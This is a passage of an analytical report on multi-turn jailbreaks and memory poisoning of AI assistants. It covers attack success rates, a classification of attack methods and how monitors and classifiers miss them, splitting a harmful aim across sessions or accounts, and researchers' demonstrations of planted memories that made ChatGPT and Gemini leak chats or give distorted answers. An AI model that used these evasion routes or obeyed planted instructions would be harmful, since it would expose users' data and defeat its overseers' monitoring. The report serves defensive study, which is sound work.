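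Cisco's multi-turn attack success rate for GPT-5.2 was 23.5%. *AMT-X* (2026), which describes another multi-turn attack, reports 86% for the same model, or 57% counting only full successes. Each attempt could run for up to 15 turns, but the researchers made only seven attempts on the model. Four full successes in seven attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 84%.

The definition of success can affect results more than the choice of attack. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing models, scores the same conversations by a strict standard and a lenient one. Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4o on 28% of 200 requests by the strict standard and on 73% by the lenient one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 50% and 84%. Comparing Gemini's lenient score with GPT-4o's strict score would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two models.

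Turn limits favour some attacks over others. In the *MUSE* tests, which allowed ten turns, 39% of one strategy's successes came in the first three. Crescendo's successes accumulated more steadily up to the tenth turn, so a lower limit would reduce its success rate more. Wei and colleagues gave failed X-Teaming attacks five more turns, which raised the success rate against GPT-5.6 Luna from 13.8% to 22.0%. Returning instead to the most promising point in the attack and keeping only the necessary messages raised the rate to 33.9%. Longer histories don't always help the attacker, and some old messages may hinder the attack.

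Retries can have an even larger effect. Running Crescendo ten times per request raised its success rate against GPT-4 from 56% to 98%. *MT-JailBench* warns that one attack may outscore another because it has a larger search budget, not because its prompts are better. A success rate therefore means little without the number of turns, the number of retries and the standard for success.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This measure accounts for retries, since each one adds to the attacker's cost.

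### Whether extended reasoning helps

Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them consider where a conversation is going. Cisco tested Grok 4.1 Fast with this setting on and off. Turning it on cut the multi-turn success rate from 88.3% to 43.5% and the single-turn rate from 34.2% to 24.0%. Cisco used the same prompts and test program for both settings, so this comparison avoids many of the problems with comparing different models.

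This result covers only one model, and the reasoning version still had the third-highest multi-turn rate in the study. ActorAttack and the later attack that hid its purpose both worked on OpenAI models that reason before they answer. These two studies show that reasoning models remain vulnerable, but not how much the reasoning helped, because neither compared the same model with reasoning on and off.

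Conley and Chang want developers to publish the safety effects of such settings. A customer who turns reasoning off to save money or time could otherwise get a much more vulnerable model than the published score suggests.

### What a single-turn score leaves out

A single-turn jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is better controlled than Cisco's comparison in one respect. Testers grade a model's answers to a set of ordinary prompts, rewrite those prompts using known jailbreak techniques, and grade the model again. MLCommons calls the drop in performance the Resilience Gap. Because the rewritten prompts keep the original aims, different subjects can't explain the drop. MLCommons reports that all 39 models in version 0.5 did worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test.

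MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* doesn't name the models tested, so a buyer can't use the results to choose between them. Each test also ends after one reply. In Cisco's data, a buyer who saw only the single-turn attack success rates would prefer GPT-5.4 (2.7%) to Nova 2 Lite (34.1%), although GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate was three times Nova 2 Lite's.

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method for the next version of MLCommons' benchmark. It uses only single prompts so that other organisations can repeat the tests, and it excludes multi-turn attacks and indirect prompt injection. A buyer therefore could not use a good score to judge an assistant's resistance to Crescendo or to a hostile email that plants a memory.

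Maple and colleagues also decided not to publish model scores yet, because they hadn't measured the automated judges' reliability for each type of attack. A judge can be accurate overall and still do badly on one type, for example when a jailbreak makes the model answer in an unusual format. The judge might then count a successful attack as a failed one. Cisco's report names all 15 models it tested, but gives no figures for its judge's accuracy on any of the five strategies.

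## A classification of 45 multi-turn jailbreaks by how intent is organised

In the August 2026 paper that also compared escalation with repetition, Li and colleagues classify 45 multi-turn jailbreaks by how the attacker organises a harmful aim across messages, branches and sessions. They address how much of a conversation a monitor must read to detect an attack, which success rates don't measure.

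### The attacker, the target and the judge

The classification rests on a model of an attack as a loop with three parties. The attacker has an aim, $T$. At turn $t$ the attacker chooses a plan, $\sigma_t$, and writes a message, $q_t$, in view of the conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$. The target model then writes a reply, $r_t$:

$$q_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T, H_{t-1}, \sigma_t), \qquad r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1}).$$

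Here $\pi$ is the attacker's way of turning a plan into messages, and $V$ is the target model. The sign $\sim$ means that the output of either can differ between tries. After each turn, a judge scores the outcome against $T$. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold before the turns run out.

The researchers tell the judge the aim of the attack, whereas a company's monitor has to infer it from whatever text it can read. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish between the judge and the monitor. A judge's verdict that an attack succeeded is not evidence that a monitor could have caught it in time.

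### The four categories

An attacker can organise the aim through the messages, through the plan, across several related conversations, or by dividing it into parts. The guessing game, in which the assistant has to keep the word "lighthouse" secret, can illustrate all four.

In dialogue escalation, the attacker arranges the messages so that the last one looks like a natural continuation. The player who asked about buildings and the sea before requesting a rhyme used this technique. Foot-In-The-Door, which asks steadily more harmful questions, is classified only as dialogue escalation.

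Strategy refinement concerns the attacker's plan. A player trying to get the assistant to say a particular word might try a rhyme, then switch to a crossword clue when the assistant avoids it. X-Teaming is an example because its AI agents revise their plan as the target replies, although it also escalates. None of the 45 methods has the refinement label alone, probably because a plan only has an effect through the messages that carry it out. Despite its name, the category also includes attackers who write a schedule in advance and never revise it.

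In trajectory branching, the attacker opens several copies of a conversation, compares the answers, and continues with whichever copy revealed the most. Tempest, for example, searches a tree of possible conversations and uses signs of partial compliance in one branch to guide the others. An attack gets this label only if what the attacker learns in one attempt steers the rest, so running several separate attempts side by side doesn't qualify.

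Session splitting divides the aim across separate sessions. The player asks in one session how many letters the word has, asks in another what it rhymes with, and works out the answer on paper. Context-Fractured Decomposition, an attack on agents that use tools, is the only method labelled solely as session splitting. It spreads the pieces over separate tasks and joins them through the agent's saved output.

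The categories overlap, and a method gets every label that describes an essential part of how it works:

| Method | Labels | What a monitor has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-In-The-Door | Escalation | One session |
| Crescendo | Escalation, refinement | One session |
| Tempest | Refinement, branching | Linked branches |
| Human red teamers in the Scale AI study | Escalation, refinement, branching | Linked branches |
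| Context-Fractured Decomposition | Splitting | Linked sessions |

Crescendo counts as both escalation and refinement because the attacker bases each question on the model's latest reply. Some of these labels could have been different. For example, Foot-In-The-Door asks the model to revise an answer that falls short, which is a little like refinement. Crescendo has no branching label, even though an attacker who edits a refused message leaves an abandoned branch behind.

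Of the 45 methods, 40 have the escalation label and 32 have the refinement label, but only eight have branching and three have splitting.

### How the researchers built it

Li and colleagues searched six online collections of research papers, followed citations in both directions, and last updated the search on 10 August 2026. They found 60 separate records and rejected four. The remaining 56 were the 45 attack methods and 11 surveys, benchmarks and earlier classifications that they used for comparison.

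The classification covers attacks that involve at least two messages and their replies, or that coordinate several conversations. It excludes single prompts that contain a made-up dialogue, attacks prepared offline and sent as one request, and studies of memory or prompt injection that don't test for a jailbreak. The email that tricked the bakery's assistant into copying invoices to a stranger would be excluded because it harms the user without making the model produce forbidden output. SpAIware probably would be too, for the same reason.

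A second reviewer checked the labels and agreed with the first on 40 of the 45 methods. They settled the other five by going back to the original papers. Most disagreements were about whether an attacker changed plans during the attack or only while preparing it, and whether several branches counted as coordinated exploration. The same distinctions make Foot-In-The-Door and Crescendo hard to classify. Agreement on escalation is weaker evidence that the labels are reliable, because nearly every method has that label.

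The paper's experiments cover only escalation and refinement. Li and colleagues found no public code for branching or splitting attacks that would let them test the components separately. Their conclusions about branching and splitting come from analysing how the attacks work.

### What each category implies for a monitor

The classification is most useful to defenders for working out how much a monitor needs to see. A monitor that reads a full session can usually see escalation and refinement. Detecting branching requires connecting related branches, and detecting splitting requires connecting separate sessions. If an attack has several labels, the monitor has to meet the requirements for all of them. A company whose filter reads one message at a time can therefore work out which kinds of attack it is likely to miss before running any tests.

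However, the labels don't fully determine the scope. Six methods have the same two labels as Crescendo, but Li and colleagues list them as detectable from a single turn. One of them follows a fixed schedule of increasingly direct questions, so its later messages may be enough to detect it. The researchers also didn't test any monitors. The evidence that a wider scope helps comes from other studies and is much stronger for whole sessions than for linked sessions.

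### Monitors that read one message at a time

Two classifiers, R2-Guard and SelfDefend, evaluate each turn independently. In tests reported in *SpecGuard* (2026), R2-Guard caught 61% of the harmful dialogues in one multi-turn benchmark and 54% in another. SelfDefend caught 68% and 59%. They also wrongly flagged between 12% and 24% of the harmless dialogues.

These classifiers are not useless against multi-turn attacks, since many such attacks contain at least one message that looks suspicious. But even a low rate of false alarms per message adds up over a conversation. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in

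$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

of harmless conversations with 20 messages. *Conf-Guard* (2026) therefore counts false refusals by conversation, as the share of harmless conversations that the guardrail halts. It also points out that most classifiers have no way to use the earlier turns when they judge the current one.

### Monitors that read the whole session

The cleanest way to test a wider scope is to change only the detector's input. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) does this with JDPI, a detector that flags a conversation if any turn triggers it. JDPI received each user message alone in one run and together with the user's earlier messages in the other.

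| | Current message only | With earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations classified correctly | 77.2% | 89.3% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 51.2% | 22.0% |

The main benefit was fewer false alarms, which is surprising given the usual argument for reading the history. A question that sounds alarming on its own can be plainly innocent in light of earlier ones. However, the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 224 conversations, and the detector still flags more than a fifth of harmless conversations, which would make it unusable in a public product.

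Larger tests have given better results. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that condenses each turn into a compact representation, compares these across the conversation, and returns to the details only where needed. This takes less computation than processing the full text together. On 14,038 conversations, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative in the test, scored 0.07 lower and had twice the rate of false alarms. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security company with an interest in such detectors.

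A monitor also has to flag the conversation before the model gives the harmful answer. A later flag may help to close an account, but it doesn't prevent the answer. *SafeDream* (2026) measures how early a warning is by counting the turns between it and the first reply that at least two of three classifiers label harmful. *SpecGuard* checks a running dialogue against written specifications. In its tests, using evidence about how the dialogue developed over time helped the monitor catch more attacks by the halfway point. Across three datasets, it found 25, 172 and 184 more harmful dialogues and raised 1, 14 and 5 more false alarms.

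### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show whether a company can afford to run a monitor on all its traffic. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. Its first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of conversations it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how attackers got around that generation of classifiers, which checked the user's prompt and the model's output separately. Some scattered a request through a long, harmless text and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model replace sensitive names with innocent ones, so that the output was hard to interpret without the prompt. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation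 that led to it.

This made the system more expensive, so Anthropic added a probe, a very small classifier that uses representations the protected model has already computed. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger exchange classifier.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
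| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the most convincing of these results. The vulnerability rates are based on 13, 2 and 1 discoveries in the three systems. At the first system's rate, red teamers would have found about four vulnerabilities in each of the other two, so the improvement could be due to chance. Anthropic compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but in the researchers' side-by-side test the rate fell much less, from 0.073%.

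Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme had found such a method for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools. All of these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rates show that reading the whole exchange is practical, but they don't measure how well it works against Crescendo because they don't separate multi-turn attacks from single prompts.

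### Training the model on conversations

Developers can also train the model itself to resist multi-turn attacks. One source of training data is XGuard-Train, which *SafeDream* describes as a collection of 30,000 multi-turn attack conversations in 13 risk categories.

It is hard to decide which turns this training should teach the model to react to. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, took successful attacks, removed one earlier turn at a time, and had the target answer the final message again. Without the removed turn, the attack failed in 47% of cases and still worked in the other 53%. Some of the turns in that 53% may look unnecessary only because another turn had the same effect, and the new answers also vary by chance. He and colleagues used the results mainly to train an attacking model, but they also trained target models with them to respond earlier to signs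 of risk, and report a better balance between safety and usefulness.

*SpecGuard* reports benchmark results for two defences that change the model's weights. Circuit breakers caught 80% of harmful dialogues on both benchmarks, and X-Boundary caught 83% and 81%. Their false-alarm rates were between 7% and 9%, so both did better than the classifiers that check one message at a time. Yet Crescendo succeeded in more than half of its automated runs against a model with circuit breakers. An attacker who can adapt is a harder test than a stored dialogue. Training also has the disadvantage that the model still has access only to the current session.

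### Linking sessions

Session splitting exploits this limit. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless parallel in which someone building a robot asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in three separate chats. The questions have little in common, and only the person who combines the answers needs to know that they belong to one project.

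The researchers split each of 600 harmful aims into five neutral-sounding questions and put them to eight models. The models answered about 90% of the questions with no sign of refusal. Even a partial refusal can leave the attacker with a usable piece. GPT-5.2 partially refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model, but its combined answers still compared well with the others' for usefulness.

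As a defence, Liao and colleagues trained a small program to search past sessions for questions that might serve the same hidden purpose as a new question, even on different subjects. A classifier then evaluates the new question and the retrieved ones together. Ordinary similarity search would do badly because it would probably return other questions about batteries. They report that their program found related questions better than much larger search models did, and helped the classifiers catch more harmful requests.

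A simpler approach keeps a record for each user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) first tests a monitor that rereads a user's most recent prompts, but an attacker can defeat it by adding harmless ones. Its second monitor stores each user's most suspicious prompts instead, so harmless ones don't push them out. This takes little storage and one extra call to a model, but it works only if the provider can trace all of a person's prompts to one user.

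An attacker can avoid that by opening new accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, study what a provider can still do when nothing connects the accounts. They assume that ordinary users also ask for each of the pieces an attacker needs, for legitimate reasons, and that the attacker's requests look no different. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the lowest success rate that even an ideal defender can achieve is

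$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right),$$

where $B$ is the number of harmless requests the defender is prepared to block, and $D$ is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Halving the attacker's success means blocking half of $D$. In the researchers' collection of 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces, $D$ is 1,998. Stopping every attack would therefore block 17.5% of those harmless requests.

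Defence is easier if ordinary users keep recognisable accounts and only attackers use new ones. An ideal defender could then stop every one-attempt attack by blocking 0.8% of harmless requests. Retries remove most of this advantage. The attack succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts at each piece and 92% of the time with sixteen.

Sun and colleagues also tested real defences, including adapted versions of published ones. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. On types of task new to the defences, every defence within these limits let at least 99% of attacks through on the first attempt and all of them on the second. One adapted design, which groups similar conversations across accounts and sends suspicious groups to a judge, blocked nothing at the settings that met the limits. The original designs may still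 work where the monitor can see everything that one person asked.

A privileged defence was given exactly what each request would contribute to which task. It could stop every attack only by combining all users' requests in one record, and it then blocked 22% of the harmless requests for the same pieces. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests but stopped no attacks. So knowing what a request is for doesn't help much unless the defender also knows who will combine the answers.

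Whether a 22% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how common such requests are. If they make up a share $\pi$ of all harmless requests, and the defence wrongly blocks a fraction $m$ of them and $b$ of the rest, the overall rate is $\pi m + (1-\pi)b$. With $\pi$ at one in 1,000 and $b$ at zero, blocking 22% of these requests would affect only about one harmless request in 4,500. A provider might accept that rate, but the people refused would nearly all be users with a legitimate need for that kind of help, such as programmers who work on security. The study can't show how common these requests are, because it used synthetic programming tasks and researcher-generated harmless requests.

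Better identification would help, but it would reduce users' privacy. To link sessions, a provider has to store users' questions and compare them across chats that users may have separated on purpose, for instance to keep a medical worry away from their work. To link accounts, it needs something harder to replace than an email address, such as a payment method or proof of identity, which some people can't or won't provide. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as one possible compromise. They also suggest limiting request rates and the tools a user's agent may run, which doesn't require the provider to know as much about the user.

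Linking requests can also lead a provider to accuse the wrong person. If three colleagues share an office account and each asks for one piece of a task, a monitor may treat them as one attacker. If the provider instead assumes that such requests come from different people, an attacker can avoid detection by splitting a task in the same way.

Branches may be easier to deal with when they come from edits to one conversation, because the provider could keep every version under the same account. An attacker who runs them from unconnected accounts would raise the same problems as one who splits sessions.

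### The same attacks sorted by technique

The catalogues that security teams use, such as MITRE ATLAS, sort attacks largely by technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2025) does this for jailbreaks only, grouping 50 strategies into seven families by how a prompt gets past the model's safeguards: impersonation and fiction, claims of special privileges, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. "Data poisoning" usually means tampering with training data, but here it means putting misleading or gradually worsening material into the conversation, whether or not the assistant saves any of it.

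The researchers don't place Crescendo by name, but it fits their category of incremental poisoning, in which the user starts innocently and brings in harmful elements over several turns. The two classifications compare as follows:

| Attack | By organisation of intent | By technique |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Escalation and refinement | Incremental poisoning, under data poisoning |
| A harmful task split among sessions | Session splitting | Closest to decomposition, under cognitive overload |
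| One prompt full of made-up exchanges in which the model complies | Excluded | Many-shot jailbreaking, under data poisoning |
| One prompt that asks the model to play a criminal | Excluded | Role play, under impersonation |

The technique labels used by Sorokoletova and colleagues cover only part of Crescendo. Incremental poisoning describes the escalating messages but not the attacker's changes of plan. They classify automated search for better prompts separately, so a program that runs Crescendo would also belong in that category. A task split across sessions fits even less well, because in their decomposition category the model puts the fragments back together, whereas a session-splitting attacker does this elsewhere. A defender who used only the technique labels could group Crescendo with a single long prompt and fail to notice that a monitor needs the conversation history to detect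 Crescendo.

Technique labels are easier to give to a detector because they describe what a user writes. The researchers labelled 1,364 adversarial conversations, most of them in Italian, from a challenge in which 48 students attacked a small Italian model. They then gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 65.9% of the attacks without the list of techniques and 78.0% with it. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques, identifying 22% of the correct families without the list and 26% with it.

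A list of 50 ways to attack a model could make a detector more likely to flag any conversation, harmful or not. The detection test contained no harmless conversations, so the rise to 78% doesn't rule this out.

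## SpAIware: instructions planted in ChatGPT's saved memory

SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's saved memory, probably falls outside the classification of 45 jailbreaks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published it in September 2024. The user only had to have ChatGPT read a malicious web page or document. From then on, in every new conversation, the Mac version of ChatGPT sent the user's messages and its own replies to an outside server.

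*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains how the attack worked. Hostile text on a web page made ChatGPT call its memory tool and save an instruction. That memory loaded into each later conversation and made ChatGPT add an invisible image to its replies. The image's address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the user's data, so the app sent the data there when it tried to load the image.

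The attack combined three weaknesses:

- Untrusted text could write to memory. ChatGPT saved an instruction from a web page, although the user hadn't asked it to remember anything.
- ChatGPT trusted its memories when it read them back. The planted instruction came up alongside the user's real preferences, and ChatGPT followed it in the same way.
- Data could leave the application. The Mac app loaded images without first checking whether their addresses were safe.

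Only the first two concern memory. In Yang and colleagues' notation, the hostile text entered memory through $U$ and came back in $c_t$. The image is outside that cycle, so a developer can block it without changing how memory works.

Unlike in session splitting, a provider doesn't have to guess which sessions belong together, because the saved memory connects them.

### How the "safety" label shaped the repair

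Rehberger had reported the image problem in April 2023, before ChatGPT had saved memories. Microsoft blocked the same flaw in Bing Chat a month later, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI introduced a link check in December 2023, but each app had to run the check before displaying a link or image, and only the web version did so, not the iPhone, Mac or Android apps.

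Saved memories made this gap much more serious. In May 2024, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* described how untrusted text could reach the memory tool through Google documents, uploaded images and web pages. The first two worked, but web pages were harder because ChatGPT at first refused to save anything after browsing. Rehberger got past the refusal a few times and concluded that OpenAI was relying on the model to refuse rather than firmly blocking the tool. A single attack could add dozens of false memories or delete all the real ones.

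OpenAI closed this report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that the attack corrupted the user's stored information and every conversation that drew on it. Security engineers conventionally protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and false memories damage integrity. They can also damage availability. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes a planted memory that stopped ChatGPT from working in any session until the user removed it.

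In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI the full SpAIware demonstration, in which the planted memory was also used to steal data. This time OpenAI released a fix. The Mac app it released in September no longer sent data out through images, but a website or document could still plant any memory.

The label seems to have limited that repair. If false memories were a matter of model behaviour, the only security flaw left was a missing check in the Mac app, and adding it was enough to close the case. OpenAI may also have had a practical reason, since a link check is ordinary code and nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore hostile text. But ordinary code could also have limited how many memories ChatGPT saved at once and stopped it from using tools automatically after untrusted text entered the chat, both of which Rehberger had recommended.

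In the bakery owner's case, the September fix would have stopped a web page from using this route to send chats to a stranger. The page could still have saved memories, because that doesn't require any data to leave the application. For example, it could have saved a memory that the flour supplier had a new bank account, or that a certain brand of flour was the best. Some companies have since used roughly the second method to promote themselves.

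The fix didn't block every way to send data out of ChatGPT either. In early October 2024, Rehberger reported an attack, described in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT fetch new instructions from a public website. An attacker could therefore change the instructions long after planting the memory. The attack sent data out through a site that the link check trusted. Rehberger again asked OpenAI to have users confirm new memories.

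In March 2026, OpenAI started a bounty programme for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers hostile text that makes an agent leak data or take a harmful action at least half the time. Rehberger's May 2024 report might now qualify if OpenAI accepted that saving a false memory is a harmful action.

### A delayed attack on Gemini

As a safeguard against direct attacks on its memory, Google's Gemini generally doesn't call sensitive tools while it processes untrusted text. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows how an attacker could get around this by delaying the tool call. The hostile document made Gemini put a conditional instruction in its summary, and the user's next ordinary reply triggered it. Gemini then handled the save as if the user had asked for it. A filter that read only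 the latest message would have missed the instruction, which was one turn back in text that Gemini itself had written. In the demonstration, Gemini recorded that Rehberger was 102 years old and used this when he asked about his age.

This attack used the two weaknesses in memory but sent no data out. Rehberger reported it in December 2024. Google rated both its likelihood and impact as low, but Rehberger thought the effect on an individual could still be significant. Google said its product team might still fix the problem, and Gemini already displayed a notice when it saved a memory.

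Google had responded to an earlier delayed attack much as OpenAI responded to SpAIware. That attack stole data through links, so Google restricted how Gemini displayed them. Techzine reports that Google then took no further steps against delayed instructions, because there was no longer a known way to get the data out. Nassi, Cohen and Yair later demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini assistants, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Permanent memory poisoning was one of their five classes of threat.

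### Tenable's route through the browsing model

OpenAI had tried to protect ChatGPT by having it pass web pages to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories or conversation. Tenable found that hostile text could still reach ChatGPT by getting SearchGPT to include instructions in its answer. The answer went into the conversation history, where ChatGPT read it as part of its own side of the conversation and could follow the instructions.

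Planting instructions in the conversation history in this way is called thread poisoning, and its effect normally ends with the conversation. Tenable made the effect last by having ChatGPT save an instruction to memory that made it leak private information with every reply. The information leaked through a gap in the link check, so the full attack used all three of SpAIware's weaknesses. The attacker could plant the hostile text in a comment under someone else's blog post, but still needed their own web pages to get the data out.

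Tenable sent OpenAI the details of the flaw in *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (2025) on 30 December 2024, asked for a status update six times by mid-March, and published the advisory with the flaw still unpatched. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) also lists no fix for the gap in the link check.

OpenAI did act on a related flaw, in which a link to ChatGPT could contain a prompt that ran as soon as the user clicked. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) says that a first fix in April 2025 did not solve the problem. By July, OpenAI had added protections against automatic submission and improved the link check.

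Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* described another gap in the link check that exposed past chats as well as memories. OpenAI tightened the check again around August 2025. In November, Tenable wrote that OpenAI had fixed some of the flaws it reported but that several attacks still worked on GPT-5. Tenable's published demonstration of the memory attack used GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether that attack still worked on GPT-5.

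### ZombieAgent and the rules on memory

By the time the security company Radware reported its own attack in September 2025, OpenAI had also put two restrictions on memory itself. ChatGPT couldn't use memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, which links it to a service such as Gmail. It also couldn't open an attacker's links from a saved memory. Of all the changes made in these cases, only the restriction on links limited what a planted memory could do once ChatGPT had saved it.

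Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains why the restrictions weren't enough. A file the user shared could still write to memory, and ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. Radware's file planted an instruction to look up a certain email before every reply and follow the instructions in it. The links were in the email, so the ban on links from memory didn't apply. Radware also found a way to send data out without breaking OpenAI's rule that ChatGPT must not alter links.

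ZombieAgent therefore used all three weaknesses. The researchers also showed that it could do harm without stealing anything. They altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice, and a better link check would not have prevented this.

OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, and Radware published its findings in January 2026. Neither Radware nor SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* explains what OpenAI changed. The fix may have covered shared files and the order in which ChatGPT uses its tools, or only the way data was leaked.

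Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations and reported no real victims. Radware reported a 100% success rate for one version of its attack, whereas Rehberger's first attempts to write memories from web pages worked only occasionally. Later studies have measured success rates for memory poisoning more systematically.

### Protections in 2026

OpenAI's most precise protection still concerns data leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT may load a web address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address newly built from private data shouldn't be in its index. If the address is unknown, ChatGPT tries a different site or warns the user. Trusting whole websites was less safe because some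 forward visitors to other sites, which is how Tenable's attack got data out.

Rehberger calls this a significant improvement, though small amounts of information can still leak. He also warns that OpenAI's developers have to remember to use the check in every product. In 2024 the Mac app lacked it, which let attackers extract users' data.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) accepts that some hostile text will get through. It describes an attack as combining a source, which lets the attacker influence the model, with a sink, which is an action that is dangerous in the wrong context. The model refuses in most of the cases OpenAI knows of. For the rest, the link check blocks the transmission or shows the user what ChatGPT would send and asks for confirmation. By the same reasoning, saving a memory is a sink, and the saved memory becomes a source in every later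 session. But the safeguards OpenAI describes mostly deal with outgoing information.

Users who handle sensitive data can turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents as a setting for people at higher risk. It reached personal accounts in June 2026, and Willison (2026) welcomed it. The setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages, may stop ChatGPT from displaying images in ordinary replies, and turns off agent mode. It does not change how memory works, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, and a hostile instruction in an uploaded file can still affect an answer. A false memory could therefore still distort replies when Lockdown Mode is on.

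The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company Check Point found in ChatGPT's web page previews. The flaw let data out even when Lockdown Mode was on, and OpenAI fixed it on 18 September 2026. As with SpAIware, the fault was in the application around the model.

The rules on writing to memory are less definite. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that some app calls, sensitive sources and connected content "can block new Memory writes", but doesn't list which ones. OpenAI also says that, depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, where anyone can send the user an email.

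Rehberger advises users to check ChatGPT's saved memories regularly and delete any they don't recognise. This was easier in 2024, when ChatGPT kept a plain list, than it is now with a summary that OpenAI says is incomplete. A temporary chat is safer for reading a document from a stranger because it doesn't use memory, although hostile text could still affect that conversation.

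## Companies that plant recommendations in assistants' memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in the memories of AI assistants, a practice it called AI Recommendation Poisoning. Unlike SpAIware, which was a researcher's demonstration, this practice involved sending links to real people.

Most of the links sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Suppose the bakery's owner reads an article on a flour brand's website and clicks such a button. The button links to an assistant, and the link's web address contains a prompt that the assistant loads when it opens. The prompt contains the expected request for a summary of the article, followed by a request to remember the brand as a trusted source on flour. When the owner asks a few weeks later which flour to buy, the saved memory may influence the answer.

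The company's instructions arrive in the user's own message, whereas SpAIware's came from a web page, which an application can try to treat as less trustworthy than the user. One of Microsoft's safeguards in Copilot distinguishes the user's instructions from outside content, but it may not help much against a prompt that looks like something the user typed.

A company can put the instruction in a link, embed it in a document, email or web page that the assistant processes, or persuade users to paste in a prompt themselves. Microsoft names all three routes, but the companies in its data used links.

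Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a software package called CiteMET. The marketer Metehan Yesilyurt had proposed the CiteMET method in June 2025. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025) called it "SEO for AI memory". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting websites to appear higher in search results. Yesilyurt also suggested that online shops get customers to click AI share buttons before Black Friday, so that the customers' assistants would already remember the shop when asked what to buy.

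### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Many of the prompts were instructions to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source. The most aggressive ones contained whole advertisements for the assistant to save, including product features.

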